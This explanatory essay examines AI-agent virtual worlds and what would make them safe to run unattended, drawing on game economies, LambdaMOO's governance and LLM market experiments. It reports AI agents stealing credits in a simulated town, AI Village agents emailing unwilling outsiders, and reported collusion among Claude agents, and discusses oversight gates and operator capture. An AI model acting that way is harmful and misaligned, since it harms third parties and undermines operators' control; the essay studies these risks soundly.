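# AI-run economies and governments in virtual worlds, and what would make them safe to leave running

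## What is an AI-run virtual world, and when is it safe to leave running?

An AI-run virtual world is a shared online environment whose inhabitants are AI agents instead of human players. The agents own things, trade, talk to each other and, in some worlds, vote on the rules they live under. An *agent* is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) run in a loop, with a goal, a memory and tools for acting. A world is *persistent* if its state carries over from day to day, even when nobody is watching. The *world engine* is the software that stores this state and determines which actions take effect. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the engine and can change or stop it.

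### One turn in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes a town with ten residents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which the company Emergence AI runs for research. Suppose that one resident, Flora, is standing in the town hall next to another, Anchor. At the start of Flora's turn, the platform assembles a long text, the prompt, and sends it to the language model. The prompt gives the time and weather, where the other residents are, Flora's role (resource strategist), its relationships and stored memories, and the level of each of its four needs on a scale from 0 to 100. One need is energy, which falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Flora's energy is at 9, and it has no ComputeCredits, the town's currency, to pay for recharging.

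The model can act only by calling tools, one at a time. Suppose Flora first calls the tool for recharging. The call fails because recharging works only at home. Flora then calls the tool for stealing credits from Anchor. The prompt describes theft as illegal and risky, but the engine carries it out because the tool only requires the thief and victim to be close together. The engine transfers all of Anchor's credits, up to ten, to Flora and sends Flora home to hide, where the recharging tool works.

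The town forbids both theft and recharging away from home, but the engine enforces only the recharging rule. It does this with a *runtime gate*, a check that blocks an action whatever the agent thinks or says. The rule against theft is a sentence in a prompt, "Theft is illegal," and it works only as long as the model follows it. Emergence AI left theft possible on purpose, to see which agents would steal and how the rest would respond. An operator with other aims could have removed the theft tool.

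Games have always needed gates of this kind. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes an engine in which the model can write anything, but a parser extracts the intended move and a validator checks it against the rules before it takes effect. If a villager tries to use the seer's power to inspect another player, the validator rejects the move. The grid world of *TerraLingua* (2026) also gives the agent a list of allowed actions beforehand. At every step, the prompt contains this list along with the agent's observations and memory, and the agent replies in a fixed format with one action and an updated memory.

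*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of the same step. Its world is open to the public and has held tens of thousands of agents, which people can steer with long-term goals and short commands. The state x combines every agent's state with shared variables such as prices. Before an action u runs, the engine checks four conditions, each written as a function C(u, x) that returns 1 if the action meets the condition in state x and 0 if it does not. The conditions cover the agent's body (enough energy and food), its inventory (the right materials), the market, and access (the schooling or housing that a job requires). The action runs only if all four functions return 1, and a transition rule F then computes the new state from the old state, the agent and the action. Agents act at different moments, so the state can change between an agent's plan and its action.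 For example, an agent may plan to buy timber at the current price, then find that another agent's purchase has raised the price beyond what it can afford.

A gate can test only what the engine can compute. This works well for places, balances and inventories but poorly for meaning, so a gate may not be able to tell a lie from a greeting when both are sent through the same messaging tool.

An agent's memory, which it carries from one turn to the next, is less reliable than the world's state. Emergence World keeps an automatic record of events, the agents' own diaries, and a file of labelled relationships. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and email. After 40 actions, an agent decides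 what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. The summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop doubts, so an agent may remember "I checked the document" but not that it checked only half. Other agents may then read the claim and build on it. Such errors are a minor problem over an afternoon, but they can accumulate in a world that runs for weeks.

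### A society, a team or a simulation

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) names four properties that a population of agents must have to count as a society, so a virtual town doesn't qualify just because it has a currency and a town hall.

Each member of an AI-run virtual world must pursue its own interest or its user's, and be able to keep doing so even when this hurts other members or the platform. Members can share the same kind of objective, as traders do when they all want profit. A team of coding agents doesn't qualify, even if it has a planner, an executor and a reviewer, because these roles serve only the program they are writing together.

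There must also be rules and governance, meaning shared limits on what members may do and see, and a way to settle disputes and deal with violations. Agents that roam the open internet for their users may meet constantly, but nothing binds them into a collective. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules about who may do what, with a way to make decisions or settle disputes. Agents have *self-government* when they propose, vote on and change the rules themselves. Lee and colleagues do not require self-government; a platform may impose its rules.

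Autonomy, as they use the term, means that the agents make the decisions, even if a person supplied the goal. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange don't meet this definition. They operate in large numbers, under strict regulation, for competing firms, but they execute strategies that people wrote in advance, so if there is a society on the exchange, its members are the firms rather than the algorithms.

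The last property is scale and complexity. The world needs a large population whose members deal with each other over time and produce patterns that nobody could infer by studying each member individually. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. Commercial chatbots operate at a large enough scale, with billions of users, but they form no lasting relationships and don't influence each other.

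A simulation of human society differs from an AI-run virtual world mainly in its purpose. Its builders use agents as stand-ins for people, so they judge it by how closely it resembles human behavior. Fan and colleagues, for example, check whether prices in their world swing like real market prices. Lee and colleagues want to study the agents' own behavior, so for them a market unlike any human one is a finding rather than a defect.

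Lee and colleagues say that no existing system has all four properties. The simulated towns and social networks that researchers have built mostly give agents cooperative aims. Pricing experiments give them rival aims, but often with only two agents in the market. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but it is unclear from its public posts how much of the activity comes from the agents and how much from the people prompting them. The worlds described above also fall short. Emergence World's residents have personal goals, a constitution and plenty of freedom, but there are only ten of them. AIvilization has enough agents, but people steer some of them more than others. Lee and colleagues put no figure on "large" and list measuring the properties as an open problem, so whether a system counts as a society is partly a matter of judgement. That classification is also a poor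 guide to safety, because even ten agents with a working theft tool can ruin a town.

### Why leave one unattended

Akkil and colleagues built their town to observe changes in behaviour, alliances and forms of government that take days or weeks to appear. They argue that continuous human oversight would limit such a system to human speed and remove the autonomy that was the reason for building it.

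Games are left running for a similar reason. SpaceMolt is a text-based space game in which language models mine, trade, form factions and become pirates, while people watch and coach. It runs around the clock and allows one action every ten seconds, so a single agent can act up to 8,640 times a day. Nobody could approve each of those moves, and waiting for approval would spoil the game.

Other services lose their value if a person must approve each step. The best evidence comes from outside virtual worlds, from programmers who use coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default for every file it wrote and every command it ran. This made it impossible to start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*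 (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, although the 97% comes from real use. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But for long runs of small decisions, having a person approve every step is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds.

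### Five tests

Call a world safe to leave running if it passes the following tests during the hours when nobody is watching.

1. Harm inside the world stays within a set limit. The limit need not be zero, since a game about pirates needs some piracy. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt Emergence World with an engine that can refuse a crime before it takes effect. In some runs they let the engine allow crimes up to a "crime budget", with thresholds modelled on human societies. What matters is that somebody fixes the number beforehand and that the world keeps to it.

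2. Harm does not reach outsiders, meaning people who never agreed to take part. Much depends on *permeability*, the degree to which events in the virtual economy affect the outside economy, and the reverse. SpaceMolt's credits have no value outside the game. An agent with an email account or a means of payment is in a very different position.

3. People can see trouble early, while there is still time to act on it. A complete log is necessary for this and is not enough, because somebody, or some program, has to read the log and recognise what it shows.

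4. The operator can stop the world and undo the damage. Both halves are harder than they look. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that in some of the software frameworks on which developers build agents, work already under way can survive a command to cancel it. Restoring an earlier saved state has limits too: as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out, effects outside the system may stay in place after the restoration. One cautious answer is to allow only work that the operator can reverse. In an unattended overnight session that *GenericAgent* (2026) describes, the agent could inspect files, write reports, make tools and carry out reversible maintenance on the local machine, while its policy ruled out payments, publication and destructive changes to the system.

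5. No single agent, group or dishonest operator can capture the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested the case of the operator by dividing the agents among three organisations and letting one of them host the engine. With an honest host there were no crimes. When the host cheated, the engine let through 71 crimes by the host's own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent ones. This is close to true by construction, since whoever decides what counts as a crime can exempt its friends. It still shows that a clean record under an honest operator tells the other parties nothing about how they would fare under a crooked one.

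An engine that refused nearly everything would do well on most of these tests but be useless. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that, in research, overly strict rules stifle the behaviour people built the world to see. So the tests are worth applying only to worlds where agents can still do something.

Results can also differ from one test to the next, as they did in the AI Village in Christmas week of 2025. The agents were working as a team that week, and the operators had asked them to perform random acts of kindness and get confirmation that people appreciated them. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) recounts how the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public logs to trace one of them. An agent had found the email address of Rob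 Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the data attached to a code change, and wrote to him on Christmas Day. Pike was furious, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied with only the word "Stop" to the message he received.

The agents in the village divided up the work, kept careful spreadsheets and were pleasant to each other, so the world passed the test of harm inside, but it failed the test of harm to outsiders. It also did poorly on early warning, although the logs recorded every step. Some weeks before, the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them to made-up addresses, and the operators let this continue until real people complained. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said afterwards that they should probably have stepped in sooner. Stopping was easy, because the agents changed course when the operators told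 them to send no more unsolicited email. But the operators used an instruction in a prompt rather than a runtime gate, and Willison notes that shutting off the agents' Google accounts would not have been enough, because an agent with free use of a computer can sign up for another mail service. The emails already delivered stayed in people's inboxes. Nobody in the village tried to seize control of the rules that week, so its resistance to capture is unknown.

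## What happened in virtual worlds run for people?

People traded, voted and quarrelled in shared online worlds long before anyone put AI agents into one. The first such world, a text game called MUD, dates from 1979. Later worlds had crime, inflation, bank failures and an epidemic, which their operators mostly had not planned for.

### LambdaMOO hands over power and takes it back

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox PARC in California, opened it in October 1990 as a copy of his house, and players added their own rooms, objects and code. Its administrators, called wizards, could change anything in the database and also settled quarrels. As the population grew, according to Stanford's *The History of LambdaMoo*, they tried a review board of experienced players, email registration, blacklists and temporary suspensions, but still could not keep up.

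On 9 December 1992 Curtis announced that the wizards would act only as technicians and leave social matters to the players. He put nothing in the wizards' place. Three months later a player called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll", an object that could make other characters appear to act, to show two women performing violent sexual acts in the crowded living room. Furious players held a meeting but had no procedure for reaching a decision. 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO* recounts that one administrator finally banned Mr. Bungle on his own initiative. Curtis then set up a system of petitions and ballots, again by decree.

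The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin describes the system in a chapter of Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001). A player wrote a petition, collected ten signatures and submitted it to the wizards. They checked whether its subject was proper for a petition and whether it was precise enough to carry out, technically feasible, safe for the running of the world and compatible with real-world law. They could not refuse it just because they disliked it. The petition then needed signatures equal to 5% of the average turnout to become a ballot. Voting stayed open for two weeks, and the ballot passed only if yes votes outnumbered no votes two to one. By February 1996 the players had passed 44 ballots, including one that gave experienced players a command to throw out a misbehaving guest for an hour.

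Volunteer arbitrators dealt with disputes. They could confiscate objects, suspend a character or expel it permanently, and other arbitrators could vote to overturn a ruling. In one case, a player known as lucifuge2 kept moving other characters, without their consent, to places such as a cinder pile. He lost most of his commands for two months. But an arbitrator could act only on the two parties to a dispute, and another player had written the commands lucifuge2 used to move people, so those commands remained available to others.

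Two later episodes damaged the system's standing. In 1994 a mediator handled a complaint against a player called SamIAm without publishing the charges. Stivale (1997), in *help manners*, reports that one accuser also wrote to the administrator of SamIAm's real computer system before there was a verdict, and that SamIAm had to give up the game to keep his internet access. Stivale was friendly with SamIAm, and a wizard later denied that the proceedings were secret. Then, in January 1995, a character called Tchinek found a loophole in the arbitration software, which barred arbitrators from judging anyone they had already been in a dispute with. Tchinek disqualified every arbitrator by filing a dispute against all of them at once and then withdrawing it. The wizards closed the loophole, but voters rejected the more ambitious reforms, including a bill of rights.

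On 16 May 1996 the wizards took back the right to make social decisions. The players kept their petitions and arbitrators, but the wizards could now veto either. Stivale reprints the full statement, in which the wizards explain unusually frankly why they were still needed after three and a half years of self-government.

Part of the reason was that every law had to become code, which only wizards could install. Mnookin points out that turning a loosely worded petition into code requires deciding what the petition means. The wizards had promised to keep to technical questions, but they now conceded that nobody could ever separate these cleanly from social ones. In Tchinek's case, for example, patching the software also settled whether Tchinek could be put on trial.

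Ownership also mattered, because LambdaMOO ran on one machine at one site and somebody was legally answerable for it. The wizards therefore turned down a proposal to let voters elect wizards whom Curtis did not trust. They also turned down a "wizard machine" that would run privileged code with no human involved. An unattended world of AI agents would need something similar.

The remaining reason was that players harassed the wizards whenever a technical decision had social effects, and the wizards wrote that nobody had found a way to stop it. The petitions had made the place unpleasant for players too. 50 Years of Text Games describes an increasingly bitter atmosphere in which many core members stopped logging in. At a sister site, MediaMOO, the elected council could only advise the administrator. It had already dissolved itself in 1994 after less than a year, worn out by the work and unsure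 of its purpose.

Still, the players' government had real power. It passed laws and punished offenders, and the wizards kept most of its system in place. They also gave voters a new power to shut the whole world down by simple majority, with eight weeks' notice. The world was still running in 2021. *Phantoms, Crashers, and Harassers* (2020) uses LambdaMOO to argue that a community can go on governing itself only in the right institutional environment. LambdaMOO's players governed inside a machine that belonged to someone else, and they could not change that by voting.

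### Where a game's money comes from

A game's operator creates money whenever the game pays a player and destroys it whenever a player pays the game. Designers call these flows faucets and sinks. In *Ultima Online*, a fantasy game that opened in 1997, gold enters when players loot monsters or sell goods to computer-run shopkeepers, and leaves when they buy from those shopkeepers. *EVE Online*, a space game that has run since 2003, has a currency called ISK. Its main faucets include bounties and sales to computer-run buyers, both of which appear in the game's *Monthly Economic Report* for February 2021. Taxes and fees remove ISK. Apart from any fee, a sale between two players only moves money from one to the other. When an enemy destroys a ship, the money its owner paid for it stays in the game.

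Suppose 1,000 players each receive 10 credits a day from the engine and pay back 8 in fees. The engine creates 10,000 credits a day and destroys 8,000, so the total supply grows by 2,000 a day. A supply that starts at 100,000 reaches 200,000 after 50 days.

Whether prices double too depends on more than the stock. Economists write the relation as

M × V = P × Q

where M is the stock of money, V its velocity (how many times the average credit changes hands in a period), P the average price and Q the quantity of goods sold in that period. Both sides measure total spending. If M doubles, P doubles only if V and Q stay as they were. Prices need not move at all if players put the new credits in a vault, which halves V, or if they produce and sell twice as many goods. Sellers must also be free to change their prices, which a shopkeeper with a fixed price list is not.

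Whether a fee is flat or proportional to balances matters more than how much it collects at first. In the example, a flat fee of 8 credits a head lets the stock grow by 2,000 credits a day indefinitely. A daily charge of 8% on all balances also removes 8,000 credits on the first day, but it removes more as the stock grows. The stock stops growing at 125,000 credits, when the charge removes 10,000 a day and matches the inflow.

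EVE's recent figures show how loosely money and prices can be linked. The money supply grew by 5.5% in November 2025 alone, yet by February 2026 the price index for minerals had fallen by about 52% in a year, for ships by 21% and for ship modules by 13%, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026). The velocity of ISK was also falling. Mining had picked up after an expansion of the game, according to EVE Online's report for January, and The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026), a player's commentary, attributes the cheaper ships and modules to this extra mining. EVE Online reports that the faucets produced 17% more ISK in March and all the indices still fell. It reports that in April the faucets slowed, two large battles raised the value of what players destroyed, and mineral prices rose by 9%. An operator who watched only the money would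 have predicted the wrong direction for prices in both months.

Inflation has still been a real danger. The fantasy game *Asheron's Call* went through hyperinflation and then a collapse. Marketplace's *Online gamers, don't skip Econ 101* (2006) attributes this to operators who knew no economics. In the same programme, the economist Edward Castronova said he had seen nothing in such games that violated known economic theory.

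Correcting an economy can also go wrong. Ultima Online's designers first gave their world a limited pool of raw materials, which were supposed to return to the pool as players used things up. Players hoarded them instead, and the pool ran low, so the designers switched to open faucets and sinks, which add and remove goods without a fixed total. In 2001 they set out to make reagents, the ingredients of spells, easier to find and steadier in price. The change worked, but Moore (2001), one of the game's designers, told players in *Team Comment* that, as a side effect, leather, boards, ingots and arrows had suddenly become plentiful and cheap, which hurt the people who gathered them for a living. His remedy was more fine-tuning.

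CCP Games, the company behind EVE, publishes economic data every month, including the raw files. Outsiders have used this data to find mistakes in the company's own monitoring. A chart for November 2025 put the money supply at 2,379.4 trillion ISK, down 4% on the month. The Nosy Gamer (2025) doubted this because about 20% more accounts were logged in than before, and found the true total, 2,614.5 trillion, in the data file. CCP already knew there was a problem. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for October had warned that two of its charts used different data sources and disagreed. In the forum thread on the *Monthly Economic Report* for January 2026, a player was still asking how more than 200 trillion ISK could have appeared on New Year's Eve. One of EVE's main economic measures was wrong by about 9% for months, and outsiders noticed because they could check it against other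 data.

EVE's players also elect a Council of Stellar Management, which hears about planned changes in confidence and tells CCP how players are likely to react. CCP created it in 2008, after a scandal over a developer who had secretly obtained valuable blueprints for his own alliance of players. The council gives CCP early warning and gives players some view of what CCP is doing, but it has no veto, and CCP still controls the faucets.

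### Second Life's banks

The engine can track faucets and sinks, but not a promise to pay somebody back. This caused the trouble in *Second Life*, a world without monsters or quests where people build things and sell them to each other. Its currency, the Linden dollar, can be exchanged for US dollars. Residents opened banks with in-world cash machines and offered interest of up to 60% a year, according to The Escapist. Neither the operator, Linden Lab, nor any government supervised these banks.

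The best known was Ginko Financial, a bank in Second Life. In the summer of 2007 Linden Lab banned gambling, which wiped out about 5% of Second Life's economy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007). Depositors soon began to pull their money out of Ginko, and on 27 July it suspended withdrawals. Its head, who used the name Nicholas Portocarrero and would not give his real one, said that whenever he topped up the reserve, people drained it almost at once. Ginko then announced on its website that it would limit withdrawals to 5,000 Linden dollars a day, about US$19, according to Duranske's *Ginko Financial Suspends then Limits Withdrawals* (2007). At that rate a depositor with US$1,000 would have needed 53 days to withdraw it. Ginko collapsed in August and cost its depositors an estimated US$750,000, according to The Week's *A virtual bank crisis*.

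Ginko may have been an honest bank or a pyramid scheme. An honest bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps a small reserve, so it can fail if everyone withdraws on the same day, even when its loans are good. A pyramid scheme has no good loans and pays old customers with new customers' deposits. In *Virtual banking*, Koster, a former lead designer of Ultima Online, mentions both possibilities and does not choose between them. From the outside, the two look alike until the withdrawals begin. Finding out which one Ginko was would have taken an audit, and nobody had the authority to demand one.

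In January 2008 Linden Lab banned unlicensed banking in Second Life. Its *Policy regarding inworld banks* prohibits anyone from offering interest or a direct return on investment through an object in the world without proof of a government registration or a financial charter. The company removes offending cash machines and may suspend the owners or take their land. It had considered supervising the banks itself but decided against it, saying in a statement quoted in *Linden Lab Moves to Restrict Banking in Second Life* that it was not a banking regulator and could not start acting as one.

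The ban itself also hurt the banks' customers. ABA Journal's *Second Life Lesson* reports that some banks had been paying interest as promised while others gambled the deposits away, and that after the shutdown customers could not withdraw their money from the machines. The Week describes a fresh run on the banks that week. Linden Lab had tolerated banking for so long that by 2008 it could not end the business without hurting the people it meant to protect.

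In a similar case in 2009, an executive of Ebank, a player-run bank in EVE, sold depositors' ISK to other gamers for real money. Opinio Juris' *Financial Scams and Lessons from the Metaverse* (2009) quotes a New York Times report that, according to chatter among players, up to 10% of deposits were lost. The game engine treated each transfer as one player giving money to another, which the rules allow.

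### Corrupted Blood

In September 2005, an epidemic began in the fantasy game *World of Warcraft* without anyone needing to misbehave. Blizzard Entertainment, which runs the game, had just opened a dungeon whose last monster infected its attackers with an effect called Corrupted Blood. The effect drained a character's health every few seconds and spread to anyone standing close by. Blizzard intended it only as a hazard of that fight, in which strong characters would either win or die within minutes.

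Some players fight alongside a pet, which they can put away and call back later. The game saved the pet's condition when it was put away, so a player could put away an infected pet in the dungeon, travel to a city, and call it back in a crowd, where it spread the disease. Computer-run guards and shopkeepers caught the disease, survived, and passed it on to everyone who came near. Weak characters died within seconds, came back to life and caught it again.

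Blizzard tried to impose quarantines, but players ignored or evaded them. It ended the outbreak by resetting servers and changing the effect so that pets could no longer spread it. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, the epidemiologists Eric Lofgren and Nina Fefferman were struck by how people had behaved. Some healers rushed in to treat strangers, other players came out of curiosity, and a few spread the disease on purpose.

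Blizzard had limited where the fight could take place but not where its effects could spread. It was lucky that the damage could be undone, because dead characters in this game come back and a reset can clear an infection. Resetting Second Life would not have recovered the dollars that Ginko's depositors lost, which is one reason links to real money matter so much.

### Would it have gone the same way without people?

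These worlds are famous because something went wrong in them, so they are poor evidence of how often such things happen. They are better evidence of the mechanisms, and some of those mechanisms don't depend on human players. The stock of credits in the example doubles in 50 days whether the players are people, language models or simple scripts. The Corrupted Blood outbreak required only that a player put a pet away at the wrong moment. The game engine doesn't record a bank's promise, whoever makes it. And somebody will own the machine that runs a world of AI agents, hold the privileged commands and be answerable under the law, however many votes the agents have.

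Other outcomes depend on what the inhabitants want. How fast money circulates depends on traders' habits, so an operator whose traders are AI agents has to measure it again. Greed or trust drew people to 60% interest, and malice or boredom led some to spread a disease or harass a wizard. AI agents may be calmer, but a run like the one on Ginko can happen without panic. A depositor who wants its money back and suspects the reserve is too small to pay everyone has good reason to withdraw first, and an agent instructed to protect its balance can work that out.

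A bank run would be worse among AI agents because they act faster than people. Ginko's customers had to hear the news, log in and walk to a cash machine. An agent in SpaceMolt can act every ten seconds, so a bank there could run out of money before its operator had read the first complaint. The same agent could take about 120,000 actions during the two weeks that a LambdaMOO ballot stayed open, so a world of such agents would go ungoverned for most of its history if its rules kept human deadlines.

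In voting, too, ten signatures show some public support when ten different people have to give them. LambdaMOO's players had to forbid anyone to "exploit the use of multiple characters to beat the system", even though running a second character was a chore for a person. Copying an agent takes one command, so meeting a threshold that counts characters shows very little public support unless the operator also controls who may create characters.

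Human players also alert operators to problems by complaining and leaving. Linden Lab acted on the banks after residents protested, EVE's players found the faulty chart, and LambdaMOO's regulars gradually left while its politics became bitter. AI agents stay logged in for as long as somebody pays for the computing, so their operator can't rely on a drop in numbers to detect a problem.

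## Can AI agents run a working market?

The people who joined *EVE Online* or *Second Life* already knew how to trade. They had prices in mind, compared offers and walked away from bad ones. AI agents have learned a lot about markets from their training text, but that doesn't mean a few dozen of them can run one.

There is good evidence that AI agents can trade, which means finding a partner, agreeing on terms and completing the exchange. How well their markets get goods to whoever values them most depends heavily on the rules and the model. None of the experiments below tests whether agents can create a market that nobody designed for them.

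### What a market has to achieve

Suppose four buyers and four sellers trade a single good, and each of them can trade one unit. The buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and none will pay more than that. The sellers' costs are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none will accept less. When a buyer with value v buys from a seller with cost c at price p, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. Together they gain

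(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

The price determines how the buyer and seller split the gain from a trade, but the size of the gain depends only on who trades. Economists call the total gain from all trades the *surplus*.

The surplus is largest when the three buyers who value the good most trade with the three sellers who have the lowest costs: (10 − 2) + (8 − 3) + (6 − 5) = 14. A fourth trade would reduce the surplus by 3, because the unit costs the seller 7 and the buyer values it at 4.

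If the price settles between 5 and 6, nobody has to work this out in advance. At 5.50, the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 want to buy, the sellers at 2, 3 and 5 want to sell, and the other two stay out. At 4.50, three buyers would compete for only two units, so one of them would offer more. Economists call the point where supply and demand match the *competitive equilibrium*.

A market's *efficiency* is the surplus it achieves divided by the largest surplus possible. If the third trade fails, efficiency is still 13/14, or 93%, because that trade was worth only 1. If instead the buyer at 6 takes the place of the buyer at 8 and only two trades happen, the surplus is (10 + 6) − (2 + 3) = 11, and efficiency is 79%. Both cases have two trades, but efficiency is much lower in the second because one of the units goes to a buyer who values it less.

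A market can also make too many trades. If the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 7, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 5, the buyer at 6 from the seller at 3, and the buyer at 4 from the seller at 2, all eight traders can gain, but the total surplus is again only 11.

Calculating efficiency requires knowing every trader's value or cost. Experimenters know these because they assign them, but the operator of a live world usually doesn't and has to judge the market by visible measures such as prices and the number of trades.

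### An auction that moves one cent at a time

Most financial exchanges use a *continuous double auction*. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and they trade as soon as a bid meets an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people who knew only their own value or cost could find the competitive price in this auction within a few rounds. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated the experiment with AI agents.

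The experiment had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with private price limits between $0.75 and $3.25. The competitive price was $2.00. In each round, a program gave out up to 300 turns, each to a randomly chosen agent that had not yet traded. That agent could post an offer, which counted only if it beat the best offer on its own side of the market. The prompt included an instruction to maximise profit and the history of all offers. Each model did ten runs of five rounds each.

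To measure how closely prices gathered around the competitive price, the researchers used

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

where P₀ is the competitive price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of actual prices around it. A lower α means a tighter market. Smith's human traders brought α down from 11.8 in the first round to 3.5 in the fifth. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini it fell from 27.6 to 11.7. With the larger GPT-5.4, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it went up and down without settling, and Gemini's markets ended with more scattered prices than they started with. Efficiency rose from 79% to 91% with GPT-5.4 mini. It ranged from 58% to 83% with Gemini and from 36% to 67% with GPT-5.4.

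Most of the trouble arose because the agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent, which keeps as much profit as possible. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes 100 steps, a third of the turns in a round. GPT-5.4 agents mostly refused to trade until the gap had almost vanished, and the round often ended first. Gemini agents accepted offers across a gap of about 50 cents. Buyers in GPT-5.4 mini's markets often raised the best bid by more than 25 cents at once, which helped trades happen.

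GPT-5.4 could also make oddly generous offers. Whichever side moved second almost always opened at its own limit, the price at which it would make no profit.

Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best, but they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. They concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades, though they consider slowness a fault in itself. They compare the models with people on prices, because they give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders.

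The number of trades is also an imperfect measure of how well the market works. At the competitive price there are six trades, but the sixth is between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of exactly $2.00, so it adds nothing to the surplus. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 6.2 trades in the last round and still lost 9% of the surplus, probably because the wrong agents were trading, as in the busy market with a surplus of 11.

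These results also make cheating harder to recognise. Agents can keep prices high by colluding, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among groups of Claude agents. But a high price is weak evidence of collusion if honest agents also fail to reach the competitive price.

### Changing the rules and keeping the traders

The auction, and not just the agents, may be partly to blame. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested this by changing only the trading rules. His markets closely resembled the example above, with four buyers, four sellers and three worthwhile trades. The buyers' values were 100, 90, 70 and 50 and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85, for a maximum surplus of 120. He tested four models and ran ten markets of five trading periods each for every combination of model and rules.

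In a call market, every agent submits one sealed bid or ask. A program sorts the bids from high to low and the asks from low to high, then pairs them off as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. In a posted-offer market, each seller names a price, then all the buyers simultaneously choose a seller or pass. A posted-bid market reverses the roles. In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers and sellers at random, each names one price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Chupilkin's double auction gave each agent only one turn per period, so no agent could raise its bid a cent at a time.

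The table gives the share of the maximum surplus that each market achieved, in per cent.

| Trading rules | All four models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
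| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The call market does well because the agents need little skill to use it. In the earlier example, if the buyers with values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 each bid 1 less than their value, and each seller asks 1 more than its cost, the bids are 9, 7, 5 and 3 and the asks are 3, 4, 6 and 8. The program makes two trades and stops, because the third bid of 5 is below the third ask of 6. All eight agents have misstated their limits, but sorting still puts the highest-value buyers and lowest-cost sellers first, so the market loses only its least valuable trade and achieves 13 of the 14 possible units of gain.

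Posted prices have no such protection. If three buyers all choose the cheapest seller, only one of them can buy. The posted markets averaged about one and a half trades per period, so the agents kept missing valuable trades. The third trade was worth only 5 of the 120, so a market that reliably made the two best trades would have reached 96%.

The rules also determined which side profited more. Buyers took 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices tended to set them in the other side's favor, so an operator who chooses one of these rules for convenience also chooses which side gains more.

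Prices in the bargaining markets were the closest of all to the competitive range, but these markets lost almost half the surplus because many pairs never agreed. An operator who watched only prices would have judged the least efficient market to be the healthiest. Bargaining also had more periods with no trade at all, which an operator can count without knowing anyone's private values.

Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the whole surplus in the call market but only about a third of it in the double auction, so a model's performance under one set of rules is weak evidence of how it will do under another. Chupilkin used a single pattern of values and costs, and the exact percentages will become outdated because newer models have overtaken the ones he tested. Still, the rules affect results enough that an operator should test them along with the model.

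### Markets without prices

Schools and nurseries usually fill their places by matching applicants' preferences with their own priorities, rather than by auction. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared ways of doing this with five agents on each side, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some markets, the agents negotiated freely in conversation for up to 30 rounds. In others, each applicant submitted a ranking and a program worked out the matches.

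Without prices there is no surplus to add up, so the researchers used two other standards. A result is *stable* if no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to the partners they got, since such a pair would have a reason to abandon the arrangement. A result is *Pareto efficient* if no applicant can do better without another applicant doing worse.

The *deferred acceptance* procedure guarantees stability if applicants rank honestly. Each applicant applies to its first choice. Each institution provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. An institution can drop the applicant it holds if one it prefers applies later. The procedure ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

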